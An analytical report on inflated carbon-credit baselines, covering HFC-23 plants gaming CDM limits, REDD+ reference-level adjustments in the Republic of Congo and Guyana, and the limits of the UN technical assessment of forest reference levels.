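Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request for stricter rules, gives figures for each plant. Before the scheme, waste ratios ranged from 1.64% to 5.44%, and at many plants they changed a good deal from year to year. Afterwards, most plants ran exactly at or just above the highest ratio for which they could claim credit.

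Two plants each used up their yearly allowance of creditable production early and could earn nothing from their waste for the remaining months. Both had run above their limits while credits were available, but then ran at much lower waste ratios, 1.1% in one case. A third plant made 15–20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its allowance, then cut back. It shut down in April 2008 and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year. According to EIA, another campaign group, the CDM's own methodology panel investigated the request and confirmed its specific concerns.

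Munnings and colleagues dispute that these projects did the climate much harm overall. Baselines stayed fixed while developing countries were making more refrigerant, so the plants also destroyed some waste for which they received no credit. In the version of the model closest to the actual scheme, with a mid-range forecast of business as usual, the plants received credit for destroying 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that would not have been emitted anyway, but they also destroyed 5,941 tonnes that would have been emitted and received no credit for it.

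That balance depends on the forecast. Under a lower forecast, the plants received excess credits for about 118 Mt of carbon dioxide, while under a higher one they cut 503 Mt more than they received credit for. The middle forecast used a growth rate that one expert suggested. In any case, the rough balance came from a cautious baseline rule and very cheap abatement. Munnings and colleagues doubt that other kinds of project would stay in a scheme that left so many of their reductions unpaid.

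Regulators later removed the safeguards from some Russian projects. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) examined a sister scheme to the CDM in which the host country could approve its own projects. Two Russian chemical plants earned credits for burning HFC-23 and another potent greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride. In 2008 and 2009, two of the three projects at these plants applied the CDM's limits on how much waste gas could earn credits. In June 2011 they dropped the limits and backdated the change to January 2010.

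From the second quarter of 2011, waste at the plants rose abruptly to unprecedented levels. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, while production changed less. The third project never had limits, and its waste also rose well above historical levels. At one plant, sulphur hexafluoride waste reached 16.9% of useful output, compared with 2% before the plant could earn credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the two plants received 28–33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of their credits for the periods without limits. An independent auditor had approved the plants' figures.

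Deliberate clearing on the scale of the Russian fraction seems unlikely in a forest country. A plant manager can change the waste ratio by adjusting the process and change it back the following month, but a government has to influence thousands of farmers and companies, and it can't restore an old forest afterwards. Credits for forest carbon are also worth less compared with what people can earn from the land. However, delaying a policy until the baseline years are over costs little and is easy to deny, and the factories show that sellers notice when such tactics are profitable.

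### Rules on dates and past years

Payers can remove much of this freedom by prescribing the lengths of the two periods. Gamarra and colleagues compare the main programmes: ART-TREES, a standard run by Architecture for REDD+ Transactions; Verra's programme for whole jurisdictions; and the Carbon Fund of the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, which the World Bank manages and which buys reductions from countries.

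| Programme | Reference period | Crediting period | Credit for earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART-TREES | 5 years | 5 years | Up to 4 years before the country submits its concept note |
| Verra, jurisdictional | 4–6 years | 4–6 years | Up to 5 years |
| World Bank Carbon Fund | 10 years, unless the country justifies another length | Flexible, often 5 years | None before the payment agreement, under the 2020 rules |
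| UNFCCC reporting | Flexible, mostly 10 years | Flexible, often 5 years | No payment |

Gamarra and colleagues recommend moving from five-year to ten-year reference periods. A ten-year average would predict future deforestation better, and it would halve what early clearing earns in the first crediting period. But countries would have to rely on older satellite images, which are less accurate.

Fixing the length of the reference period does little good if the country can still choose when it begins. Suppose clearing runs at 100,000 hectares a year, except in years 5 and 6, when it reaches 150,000. At the end of year 10 the government applies to a programme with five-year periods. If crediting starts in year 11, the reference period covers years 6 to 10 and the level is 110,000 hectares. If the government can backdate the start by four years, the reference period covers years 2 to 6 and the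 level is 120,000. Without any new policy, it collects credits for 100,000 hectares over five years, instead of the 50,000 it would get by starting in year 11. When it applies, it also already knows how much was cleared in four of the five crediting years.

Schneider and colleagues would forbid backdating altogether, for two reasons. If clearing fell in the backdated years because of outside events, the country would receive credit for luck. If it fell because of the government's own measures, the government had adopted them before it knew whether credits would pay for them, so it might have adopted them without the money.

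A ban on backdating can also give governments a reason to delay protecting forest. If reductions made before the start date earn no credit but still lower the average, a government does best to wait until the programme has accepted it before protecting any more forest. Under the five-year rule, each hectare it saves while waiting reduces its later credit by one hectare. Accepting applications quickly would reduce this problem, and so would allowing backdating only to the day when a new, documented policy took effect.

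Gamarra and colleagues favour limiting backdating and requiring credible evidence that links the claimed start of mitigation to real activities. The draft of TREES 3.0 that Schneider and colleagues reviewed in September 2025 required less. A country had to submit a plan, but the plan could consist of measures already under way, and nobody had to check that the country carried them out. Schneider and colleagues wanted an accredited auditor to check the plan, and crediting to begin no earlier than the new measures.

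The ICVCM, which awards a quality label to carbon credits, sets a stricter condition for countries with much forest and little deforestation that use TREES 2.0, the existing version of the standard (ICVCM 2026). For their credits to get the label, these countries must describe what they did to reduce emissions during the five-year reference period and supply evidence. A government that had let clearing rise in those years would find that harder to do.

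In January 2021 the World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility loosened its stricter rule on past years by changing its definition of when a crediting period starts. REDD-Monitor's *The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's latest hot air scam* (2021), a hostile blog post, quotes a reply in which the German government puts the resulting payments for past reductions at 12% of the Carbon Fund's total. The government got that figure from the facility, and REDD-Monitor questions how the facility calculated it.

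Munnings and colleagues conclude from the refrigerant plants that a scheme should not be announced while sellers can still influence the baseline years. A cut-off date in the past fully prevents this for the first baseline, but by the first renewal everyone knows which years will count. Keeping the original years for longer would remove the incentive again, but the level would drift further from business as usual. For REDD+, it is largely too late to choose baseline years before sellers could anticipate payments, because governments have been negotiating these payments since 2007 and a five- or ten-year reference period ending today falls entirely within that time.

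Longer commitments would also help. If a country had to stay for several crediting periods, levels set too high by chance would tend to offset those set too low, and the country could not earn credits against a generous level and then leave. Schneider and colleagues recommend a minimum term for all participants. The draft already required a 20-year term for credits that airlines could use under their international offsetting scheme.

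The payer also has to keep to any of these rules when breaking it looks attractive. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel 2011), a comment on Schneider's article, models a developer who can build a polluting plant that is profitable only with credits. The regulator would rather the plant were not built, and may announce that it will not issue credits. But once the plant is running, the pollution continues unless the regulator issues credits to get it cleaned up. The regulator therefore issues them, and the developer, who expected this, builds the plant.

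The regulator in this model knows the true baseline exactly, so better data would not solve the problem. Repeating the game does not solve it either. A donor who cares about a forest is in a similar position if a government has already let clearing rise and asks for a reference level that reflects the increase. Calel concludes that the payer must be able to commit credibly to withholding credits. If it cannot, he suggests paying for such reductions directly from a multilateral fund.

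## Should planned development count as a reason to raise the level?

A historical average offers little to a country that has hardly cleared any forest. The UN-REDD Programme's *Emerging approaches to Forest Reference Emission Levels and/or Forest Reference Levels* (2014) puts Guyana's forest loss in the 2000s at about 0.03% a year, which is some 5,500 hectares. If Guyana had stopped clearing altogether, it could have earned about $10 million a year at $5 a tonne. But if new roads and mines had been about to triple its clearing, and the government had let it only double, Guyana would have saved just as much forest and earned nothing, because its clearing would still have been above the historical average.

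The UN decisions allow for this by letting countries adjust their levels for national circumstances. Terra Global Capital, a consultancy, worked out an upward adjustment for two heavily forested departments in the north of the Republic of Congo. Its *Emission Reductions Program Sangha and Likouala, Republic of Congo* argues that past clearing was small but that roads, a growing population and new concessions (government-granted rights to log, farm or mine an area) are opening up the forest. Busch and colleagues' model gives a further reason to raise the level, because in it clearing moved into low-deforestation countries when their levels equalled their historical rates.

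The weak point is the forecast, since Griscom and colleagues found no sign that clearing was speeding up in the most heavily forested countries.

### Payment for dropping a plan

A government can announce an oil palm plantation at almost no cost. If its reference level includes the forest clearing planned for the plantation, it earns credits when the plantation isn't built. It earns the same credits whether it gave up a serious project or never had an investor. Similarly, an AI developer paid to abandon an announced data centre would receive the same payment whether or not the project was serious.

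Clearing 10,000 hectares of forest would release 3.73 Mt of carbon dioxide if the forest holds 373 tonnes per hectare, roughly the Republic of Congo's average for the trees above ground. Including a plan to clear it raises the reference level by that amount in total, worth $18.6 million at $5 a tonne. If only one such plan in five would have gone ahead, the payer spends about $25 for each tonne of emissions actually avoided.

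If the payer corrects for this by counting a fifth of each plan, the country receives only $3.7 million for abandoning any one of them. A government with a profitable plantation ready to start will probably refuse that and build, while a government that was never going to carry out its plan will accept. The payer could end up paying only for plans that would never have gone ahead, even if it was right that one in five would. To avoid this, it has to assess each plan individually to find out which are serious.

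### The Republic of Congo's plans

The Republic of Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, submitted its first national reference level in 2016. From 2000 to 2012, it lost about 0.05% of its forest a year and its emissions averaged 19.2 Mt a year. The government added 16.3 Mt for planned development, which raised the level by 85% to 35.5 Mt.

The main source was the national development plan, under which companies would grow more oil palm, cocoa and coffee and open mines, including iron mines. The UNFCCC's *Report of the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference emission level* (2017) explains how the government converted the plan into tonnes of emissions. The government added the whole area of the new farming and mining concessions to its historical clearing, and implicitly assumed that companies would clear all the farm concessions within five years.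 It also added emissions from ten new logging concessions covering 2.6 million hectares, and assumed that none would obtain a certificate of sustainable management, although a third of the concession area had one in the reference period. That assumption raised projected emissions because Congo's method assigned conventional logging twice as much damage per cubic metre of timber as low-impact logging.

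The UN reviewers objected to most of these steps:

- The submission gave no evidence of how much of the land in recent concessions had actually been cleared, or how quickly.
- People who take jobs on plantations may give up clearing small plots elsewhere. Congo had counted the extra clearing inside the concessions but not the possible fall outside them.
- The historical average already contained some clearing for farms and mines, so adding all the new concessions counted similar pressure twice. Congo replied that it had granted no large concessions in those years, but it had also listed farming and mining as important causes of past clearing.
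- Oil palm, cocoa and coffee trees take up carbon as they grow, and Congo had not subtracted it.
- The reviewers could not see why logging companies that had not yet started work should be treated as permanently uncertified, given that certification was part of Congo's own forest strategy.

But some omissions lowered Congo's reference level. Congo left out new settlements and energy projects for lack of data, and it did not count carbon in the soil.

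The reviewers also put the planned clearing at 10 million hectares, but the adjustment cannot be based on that area. Clearing that much forest would release at least 3.7 billion tonnes from the trees above ground, more than twenty times the adjustment's ten-year total. The annual adjustment of 16.3 Mt corresponds to clearing at most about 44,000 hectares a year.

The reviewers still found the submission in overall accordance with the UN guidelines, and the adjustment stayed in the level. According to the Central African Forest Initiative (CAFI), the reviewers recommended that Congo revise the whole adjustment to reflect investment trends.

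The near-doubling of emissions that Congo forecast does not appear in the figures from its second submission. The UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference emission level* (2025) gives a level of 31.7 Mt a year, of which 13.8 Mt is again an adjustment. The remaining 17.9 Mt is average emissions for 2017–2021, about half the 35.5 Mt that Congo had projected for 2015–2020 in its first level and slightly below the old average. This is only a rough check on the forecast, because Congo had changed its maps and carbon estimates and begun counting more sources of emissions. Its forest policies may also have prevented some clearing.

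To justify the new adjustment, the government cited its 2022–2026 development plan, which includes roads, small-scale mining and special economic zones. Two of the four zones are in forested areas and together cover 1.14 million hectares. The reviewers pointed out that small-scale farming or forestry accounted for 88 of the 95 sample points where forest had recently disappeared. They asked the government to describe in detail how it had turned its circumstances into an adjustment, because the submission did not include this.

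### The Carbon Fund's cap

The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's Carbon Fund limits how far such an argument can go. Its framework normally forbids a reference level above average historical emissions. A country can get an exception if it has high forest cover and minimal long-term deforestation across its whole territory, and if its circumstances make past rates likely to underestimate future ones. The adjustment then "may not exceed 0.1%/year of Carbon Stocks", as reproduced by the UN-REDD Programme. Some summaries leave out "per year", but the allowance is annual, so over a five-year contract it can add up to 0.5% of the carbon in the forest.

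The cap depends on how much carbon the forest holds, not on how much the country has been emitting. A country with a large forest and almost no clearing can therefore set its reference level at several times its historical emissions and stay under the cap. For Congo as a whole, an extra 0.1% a year would be about twice its past rate of forest loss.

Countries can also treat a cap as a target. In 2014 Congo proposed a programme covering its two northern departments, Sangha and Likouala. Historical emissions there were 6.2 Mt a year, and Congo proposed an adjustment of 5.1 Mt, exactly the maximum. It argued that this was cautious because farming schemes in its development plans would emit 5.5 Mt a year. In its Mai Ndombe programme, the Democratic Republic of the Congo made separate adjustments for population growth and planned infrastructure, then set a third, for a conservation area, at whatever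 amount brought the total to 0.1%.

Congo later replaced most of its plan-based case with other evidence. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's *ER Monitoring Report (ER-MR)* (2023), which Congo's programme submitted, breaks the adjustment into parts:

| Reason for the adjustment | Original, five-year total (Mt) | Revised, five-year total (Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned oil palm plantations | 1.8 | 0.5 |
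| Population growth | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Rise in clearing and degradation after the reference period | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Logging | 3.0 | 10.4 |
| Total before the cap | 28.4 | 36.4 |
| Maximum under the cap | 27.0 | 32.2 |

The oil palm figure fell because the programme removed the Atama concession, which had been cancelled over illegal logging. Had Atama stayed in the level, the programme could have earned credits for a plantation that collapsed for reasons unrelated to the payments. But removing Atama alone would not have changed the original level, because the other items still added up to slightly more than the cap. When a country's items add up to more than the cap, a reviewer can remove an unjustified one without reducing what the payer owes.

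Most of the revised adjustment rests on changes that had already happened. The largest item comes from comparing clearing and degradation in 2015–2019 with the 2005–2014 reference period. For logging, the programme multiplies each year's actual harvest by 5.98 tonnes of carbon dioxide per cubic metre, the average in the reference period. This way it doesn't have to guess how much timber companies will sell, and a slump in the timber market doesn't produce credits. But before the cap, a company improves its result only by doing less damage per cubic metre, not by logging less. The exception is concessions set aside for conservation, where the programme estimates the harvest that would have taken place.

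The revised level is 15.7 Mt a year, made up of 9.3 Mt of historical emissions and a 6.4 Mt adjustment. For 2020 the programme reported 1.67 Mt of reductions for the Carbon Fund after setting some aside to cover errors and later losses of forest. Adding back the amount set aside gives 2.56 Mt, which implies that emissions were about 13.2 Mt. This is well above the historical average, so the programme would have had nothing to sell without the adjustment. REDD-Monitor's *Congo's forest emissions reductions programme* (2022) puts the contract at up to 8.35 million tonnes at $5 each, or about $42 million.

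The 2020 figure supports some adjustment, since emissions in the north had evidently risen above their old average. But if emissions would have been 13.2 Mt anyway, all the reductions for that year were unearned. All of them were real only if emissions would otherwise have been another 2.6 Mt higher.

### Adjustments without plans

A payer can also raise a country's level using a rule that doesn't depend on the country's plans. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's *FCPF Carbon Fund Methodological Framework Discussion Paper #4* (2013) mentions a "development adjustment factor" proposed by the Coalition for Rainforest Nations, a group of forest countries. Whether a government can easily manipulate this factor depends on how the factor is set. A government can raise a factor based on its own development plan by announcing a mine, but the announcement wouldn't raise a factor based on national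 income.

Guyana's agreement with Norway, dating from 2009, used an average of two deforestation rates. One was Guyana's own rate for 2000–2009, and the other was the rate for developing countries in 2005–2009:

(0.03% + 0.52%) / 2 = 0.275% a year

This level, described in 2014 after the two governments had revised their terms, was about nine times Guyana's historical rate. Nothing in the calculation suggests that Guyana was about to clear forest that fast, and the UN-REDD Programme remarks that the level reflected international conditions more than Guyana's own. But Guyana could not raise it by announcing plans for a road.

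Guyana has 18.4 million hectares of forest, assumed to hold 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. It could earn about $83 million a year, before any deduction for degradation, while continuing to clear forest at its historical rate. It would have earned nothing if its reference level had been its own historical average.

Norway and Guyana added a safeguard that reduced payments if clearing exceeded 0.056%, the 2010 rate, and stopped them at 0.1%. A rise from 0.056% to 0.1% would cost Guyana its whole payment of about $74 million, whereas without the safeguard it would still have received about $59 million. The loss would be roughly $9,100 for each extra hectare cleared, five times what the price per tonne alone would imply. The high reference level made the agreement worth joining, and the safeguard gave Guyana a strong reason to keep clearing low, but Norway still paid as if the alternative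 were a rate far above any Guyana had recorded.

Papua New Guinea's second national level uses a more modest formula, taken from the TREES 2.0 standard. According to PNG REDD+, the country multiplies 0.05% of its forest carbon stock by a score for high forest cover and low deforestation, then adds the result to its historical average. This added 5.2 Mt, or 15%, to the average of 35.3 Mt. Nobody had to judge a development plan, but a country with no plans would get the same increase if it had the same carbon stock and score, so the formula is better understood as a payment for keeping forest than as a forecast.

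### What would make a plan credible?

Evidence that a project is planned is more convincing if it would be expensive to produce when nobody intended to build the project. A signed concession is stronger evidence than a line in a development plan, but companies sometimes take concessions for the timber or to hold the land, and Atama shows that a concession can fail. Permits show that a project has met some official requirements, but the government that issues them may also be the one asking to be paid. A loan from a bank that would lose money if the project failed is stronger evidence, and construction already under way is stronger still.

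However, requiring stronger evidence, such as construction, gives a government a reason to start building, and once builders have cut a road through the forest, there is less left to protect. A payer might reasonably accept committed private finance and permits instead, provided that both date from before anyone could expect payment for cancelling the project. It could then count only the share of land that companies had cleared in similar concessions, information the UN reviewers found missing in Congo.

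Programmes require much less. Neither the UN decisions nor the Carbon Fund's two conditions call for finance, permits or construction. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, however, promised to check the infrastructure plans behind its Mai Ndombe adjustment, for example against letters approving licences. This would exclude projects with no official approval, but not approved projects that nobody will pay for.

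Checks after the contract begins can help, as they did with Atama. The UN reviewers also asked Congo to monitor whether it was carrying out its development plan. But a payer can't simply remove every abandoned project from the level, because the payments are meant to make governments abandon some of them. The payer has to find out why each project stopped, and the government usually knows more about that.

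## What does the UN technical assessment check, and what does it leave undecided?

The UN reviewers who objected to much of the Republic of Congo's adjustment had no power to remove it. Governments set the rules for these reviews, called technical assessments, in decision 13/CP.19, adopted in Warsaw in 2013. Countries choose whether to submit a reference level, but every level submitted is assessed. A country that wants payment for its results is expected to have completed the assessment.

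### From submission to published report

The UNFCCC secretariat holds one assessment session a year, in Bonn. For each submission it picks two land-use experts from a roster that governments fill, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Neither may be a citizen of the country under review or receive its funding. The UNFCCC's decision booklet gives the timetable:

1. The country submits its level at least ten weeks before the session, and the experts receive the documents at least eight weeks before it.
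2. The experts send preliminary questions and then work on the submission during the session. They have one more week to ask for clarification.
3. The country has eight weeks to answer, and it may change its level in response.
4. The experts send the country a draft report within 12 weeks of the session, or within 16 if the level has changed.
5. The country has 12 weeks to comment. The experts then have four weeks to finish the report, which the secretariat publishes.

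The process takes up to 43 weeks, but the session lasts only one week. The UNFCCC's *Technical assessment process for proposed forest reference emission levels* (2016), which looks back at the first two sessions, describes a shortage of experts. In 2015 the roster held 111 land-use experts, only 27 of them from developing countries. Some had changed jobs, retired or died. The work was so demanding that each pair of experts could handle only one submission per session, and several experts from developed countries said they could not find money for the trip. The decision did not specify qualifications for reviewers, so the secretariat offered training courses and gave preference to people who had passed the exams.

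### What the reviewers may and may not do

The decision lists what the reviewers assess:

- whether the level is consistent with the national greenhouse gas inventory, the country's official account of its emissions;
- how the country has used historical data;
- whether its information on data, methods, models and assumptions is transparent, complete, consistent and accurate, where "complete" means that an outsider could reconstruct the level;
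- which activities, gases and stores of carbon (called pools) the level covers, and why the country left out any others;
- which definition of forest the country used, and why, if it uses a different one elsewhere;
- whether the country has described its relevant policies and any changes since its last level, and whether the level assumes future changes in policy;
- whether the number agrees with the country's own description of how it arrived at it.

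The list does not include checking whether the level is close to the business-as-usual path. Reviewers can examine how a country calculated an adjustment, as they did with Congo, because the assumptions behind it are part of the method. But under the decision, they must refrain from "any judgment on domestic policies" that the country took into account. This arguably leaves them little room to say that a government is unlikely to carry out a development plan it has cited.

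The assessment's two stated objectives are to check the submitted information against the UN guidelines and to offer "a facilitative, non-intrusive, technical exchange of information" that helps countries build better reference levels. The decision does not define these words, but their meaning is fairly clear from the procedure. The experts ask questions and suggest corrections to help the country improve its calculation. They work from what the government chooses to send them, and the decision gives them no right to inspect forests or demand records.

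The reviewers cannot reject a level, lower it or set another one, because only the country can change it. The "assessed" level in the final report is the figure the country has settled on by the end of the process. If the reviewers are still dissatisfied, they can list "areas for future technical improvement", which the country may take up in a later submission. FAO's *From reference levels to results reporting* (2017) points out that the process is not meant to produce a summary judgment. Audits for carbon markets and the Carbon Fund's reviews, by contrast, end in a recommendation to accept or approve a baseline.

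There is a reasonable case for such a mild procedure, because submission is voluntary and a government that expected a public rejection might withhold its data. FAO credits REDD+ reporting with unprecedented openness about forest data in many countries, and the UNFCCC secretariat found that the exchanges built trust between governments and reviewers. These are good reasons to help countries calculate their reference levels, but they don't make the resulting levels a safe basis for payment.

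### Guyana's 2025 assessment

Guyana submitted its second national reference level in December 2024, proposing 141.9 Mt a year based on average figures for 2018–2022. According to the UNFCCC's report, the two reviewers noticed that Guyana had added 106.5 Mt of removals to its emissions when it should have subtracted them. Removals are the carbon dioxide that growing trees take out of the air.

With the correct sign, the same figures would have given a total of about −71 Mt, or 213 Mt lower. If Guyana had later reported its removals correctly against the uncorrected level, it would have appeared to improve by 213 Mt a year without any change in its forests. At $5 a tonne, that would be worth more than $1 billion a year. A later UN review would probably have caught the mistake, because it compares the methods behind a country's results with those behind its level.

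In June 2025 Guyana submitted a revised version with separate levels for emissions (32.7 Mt) and removals (−68.1 Mt). The emissions level was about 8% lower than the original level, which was 35.4 Mt without removals. Carbon Pulse's *Revised Guyana forest baselines show lower emissions, less removals after UN assessment* (2025), a trade news report, described the revision as cutting the headline figures by more than half, but most of that fall came from moving removals out of the total.

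The reviewers' other questions led to several corrections:

- **Tree growth.** For much of its forest, Guyana had used a growth rate of 2.34 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year, measured in unlogged plots, without subtracting the trees that died. The net rate was 1.02 tonnes. Guyana argued that few trees would die under sustainable management, but the reviewers replied that trees die in unlogged forests too. Using net rates reduced the removals from 106.5 to 68.1 Mt.
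- **Soil.** Guyana had assumed that all the carbon lost from the soil escaped in the year of clearing. It now spreads the loss over 20 years, as the method it was using requires. This cut average soil emissions from 67.0 to 4.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare a year. At the rate of clearing Guyana first reported, the change lowers the level by about 0.6 Mt.
- **Cleared area.** The reviewers suspected that Guyana was counting some land twice, first as degraded and later as deforested. Guyana removed the overlap, which reduced its average cleared area from 9,535 to 8,002 hectares a year and its emissions by roughly 1.4 Mt. The reviewers thought this went too far. They would have kept the overlapping land in the calculation with lower emissions per hectare.
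- **Land after clearing.** Guyana had assumed that cleared land held no carbon at all. It now subtracts the carbon in crops and in the plants on land under shifting cultivation.

The reviewers also thought Guyana was probably overestimating its emissions from degradation, because it had not linked regrowth to the areas where companies had cut timber. Guyana did not change this, and the reviewers listed it for future improvement.

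These corrections were small compared with the adjustment for national circumstances. Of the 32.7 Mt, 11.0 Mt is average historical emissions, with 7.5 Mt from deforestation and 3.5 Mt from degradation. The other 21.7 Mt is an adjustment equal to 0.1% of the carbon in Guyana's forests, which raises the historical figure by 196%. The Carbon Fund caps adjustments at the same 0.1%, but the UN decisions contain no such allowance. If a payer accepted this reference level and paid $5 a tonne, Guyana could keep its emissions at their historical average and collect about $108 million a year.

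Guyana justified the adjustment by pointing to population growth, new infrastructure, economic development, and rising gold and timber prices. When the reviewers asked about the analysis, Guyana said only parts of it used historical data to measure how these pressures affect deforestation. It gave the example of 2012, when the gold price peaked and deforestation reached 0.079%, one of the highest rates on record. On this basis it called an adjustment of 0.1% conservative.

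The example does not support an adjustment of that size. The 0.079% was Guyana's entire rate of clearing in 2012, a bad year, while the 0.1% is added to its average emissions. If Guyana cleared forest at the 2012 rate every year, with the same emissions per hectare and the same degradation as in 2018–2022, it would emit roughly 17 Mt a year, little more than half the new level. Guyana may have better reasons than the 2012 gold price to expect growth, since a country can build roads and mines faster than it has before.

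Guyana added a detailed justification to its revised submission, and the reviewers commended it. They did not say whether 21.7 Mt was a reasonable amount. They listed five improvements, including the use of separate wood densities for different timber species, but none concerned the adjustment. They concluded that the information was transparent, complete and in overall accordance with the guidelines. Congo's reviewers had examined its adjustment step by step, so scrutiny of adjustments evidently varies between assessments.

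### Nigeria, Cuba and Senegal

Three other recent assessments differ widely in how much the countries changed and in what the reviewers thought of the result.

| Country | Proposed level (Mt a year) | Assessed level (Mt a year) | Main changes | Accordance with UN guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guyana (2025) | 141.9 | 32.7 for emissions, −68.1 for removals | Sign of removals, tree growth, soil, cleared area | Overall |
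| Nigeria (2026) | 58.40 | 58.61 | Small revision, same reference period | Overall |
| Cuba (2025) | 19.2 | 20.4 | Reference period, territory, activities | Mostly |
| Senegal (2025) | −8.86 | −8.86 | Fuller documentation only | Partially |

The UNFCCC reports that Nigeria's level rose by about 0.4%. Cuba's rose by 6%, but its two figures measure different things, so the small difference between them is a coincidence. According to the UNFCCC, Cuba's first proposed level covered the east and part of the centre of the island, was based on 2014–2019, and did not include deforestation. The revised level covers the whole country, is based on 2014–2018, includes deforestation, and leaves out the conservation of forest carbon.

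Senegal's reference level is negative because, by its own estimate, its forests take up more carbon than they release. The UNFCCC's report lists 17 areas for improvement, and several concern the core of the calculation. For example, the text of the submission gave growth rates from Senegal's own forest inventories, but the spreadsheet used to calculate the level had international default values, which were significantly higher. Senegal resolved the discrepancy by putting the default values in the text, which left the level unchanged. The reviewers noted that this made the submission more transparent. They also had doubts about the national data, which included some plots with implausibly large amounts of wood, so using the national rates would not necessarily have made the level more accurate.

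Another problem was that Senegal's spreadsheet counted regrowth after a fire for only one year, so more and more forest dropped out of the calculation over time. Partly as a result, estimated net removals fell over the reference period, while the national inventory showed them rising in 2010–2018. If Senegal later corrected the regrowth in its results but not in its reference level, it would appear to have increased its forests' carbon uptake.

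The size of a revision is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a reference level. Senegal's figure did not change, yet it received the weakest of the four conclusions. It still became an assessed level like the others.

### How sellers have presented the assessment

Companies looking for carbon credits may not know how limited the review is. In a guide for corporate buyers, the Coalition for Rainforest Nations (2023) wrote that ten countries had achieved nine billion tonnes of reductions "verified by the UNFCCC", and that companies could use credits from these reductions to offset their own emissions. The Coalition works on behalf of forest countries and created REDD.plus, a platform where they can sell such credits. It also has a practical motive to find private buyers, since by its count countries had been paid for less than 4% of their results. The Coalition is involved in setting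 reference levels too, as Senegal used its software to classify land.

In *One Planet, One Paris Agreement, One Carbon Standard & Accounting System*, the Coalition's co-founders, Conrad and Bietta (2023), wrote that the UNFCCC approves a country's results only once the country has met every requirement. As evidence that the review is strict, they reported that 64 of 75 submitted reference levels (85%) had been "knocked back".

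The 64 levels are those that countries modified during the review. A modified submission can contain the same number with better documentation, as Senegal's later did. FAO found that all of the first nine countries to finish had modified their submissions, but about half had kept their overall estimate. The 85% therefore shows that reviewers nearly always ask for some change, not that they would have rejected most of the original levels.

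Conrad and Bietta acknowledge that a country has the right to ignore the review, but say that none had done so, because the reports are public and a bad one would lower the value of the country's credits. This pressure may help explain why governments correct obvious errors. It is weaker for an adjustment like Guyana's, because buyers will find no criticism of it in the public report.

Conrad and Bietta also say that UN levels rest on historical emissions, while private forest projects earn credits against baselines that include emissions that might never have happened. Yet the UN process had already assessed Congo's first level, nearly half of which was a forecast. The adjustment makes up two-thirds of Guyana's new level.

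The best-known reply, *Valuing REDD+ Activities* (2023) by IETA, a trade association for carbon markets, argues that the UN experts assess results but do not verify them. An auditor verifies a figure against specific requirements, but the UN decisions let each country choose its method, so an auditor would have no standard to apply. IETA also cites decision 14/CP.19, under which results may need further verification before countries can sell them on a market. IETA accepts that the results can represent real reductions and that countries should be rewarded for them, but it does not want companies to use them as offsets.

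IETA has its own interest in the matter, since its members worried that the new credits would harm the reputation of credits from private projects. Conrad and Bietta accuse the private market of trying to discredit a competitor. But the text of the decisions supports IETA's reading of what the assessment means. IETA overstates its case only when it says that reviewers may not find a country's figures wrong. Guyana's reviewers told the government that it had used the wrong sign, although they could not have changed the figure themselves.

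The UN's aviation body had also considered the REDD.plus platform for CORSIA, its scheme for offsetting airlines' emissions. According to IETA, the platform applied in 2019 and 2021. Both times the advisers said they could not assess it because it lacked key elements of a crediting programme. They were looking at the platform's rules and institutions, so their answer does not show whether any country's reference level was too high.

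A related dispute concerns trade between governments under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which has its own review. In a submission on behalf of Papua New Guinea, the Coalition for Rainforest Nations (2022) argued that UN practice does not allow the same information to be reviewed twice, so the Article 6 review should cover separate issues and not re-examine the forest results. But the forest review never decides whether a reference level is a fair estimate of business as usual. If Article 6 reviewers could not consider this either, a country could sell its reductions to another government without any UN reviewer having considered whether the level was fair.

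### Who decides on payment

The UN conducts a second review when a country reports its results. Two land-use experts check that the data are transparent, that the results are as accurate as possible, and that the country measured them in the same way as its reference level. They compare the results with the assessed level but do not consider whether that level was a suitable benchmark. The secretariat then publishes the results on a website, the REDD+ information hub. Decision 9/CP.19 states that this listing creates no rights or obligations for anyone, so it does not require donors to pay for the listed tonnes.

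The payer decides whether to pay and which reference level to use. FAO found in 2017 that the levels used for payments in many cases differed from those countries had submitted to the UN. Colombia, for example, negotiated its level with donors, as Guyana had done with Norway. Governments have encouraged payers to apply the UN guidance but have not required them to accept an assessed level.

Some payers require countries to go through the UN process first. Under a policy the Green Climate Fund adopted in October 2024, a country must have its results analysed through that process before the fund will pay for them (UNFCCC newsletter, 2025). Completing the process does not settle the amount, as Papua New Guinea found with its trend line.

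A company that buys credits directly from a country has no such rules unless it writes its own. If it accepts the assessed level, it pays for reductions measured against a number the seller chose. To judge whether that number is too high, it would have to separate the historical average from any adjustment and examine the evidence for each. The UN reports help because they usually give both figures and record what the reviewers questioned.

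## How far were the baselines of forest carbon projects inflated, and by what means?

Companies can also buy forest credits from single projects, such as a wildlife sanctuary or a logging concession that its owner agrees not to log. Researchers can check a project's reference level, which developers call its baseline, more directly than a country's, because there is often similar forest elsewhere in the country, under the same national laws, where nobody is paid to prevent clearing. The clearing there after the project starts gives an estimate of what would have happened inside the project area without the project. A whole country has no such comparison area.

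### Finding comparable land

Researchers choose the comparison land in two main ways. In *matching*, they divide the project into small plots and pair each one with a similar plot outside the project. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used plots of 0.09 hectares, the size of one satellite pixel. The outside plot had to be in the same country and ecological region, and at least 5 km from the project. Its land cover had to be the same type as the project plot's when the project started, and also five and ten years earlier. From the plots that qualified, the researchers chose the one most similar in elevation, slope, travel time to a health facility and surrounding forest cover.

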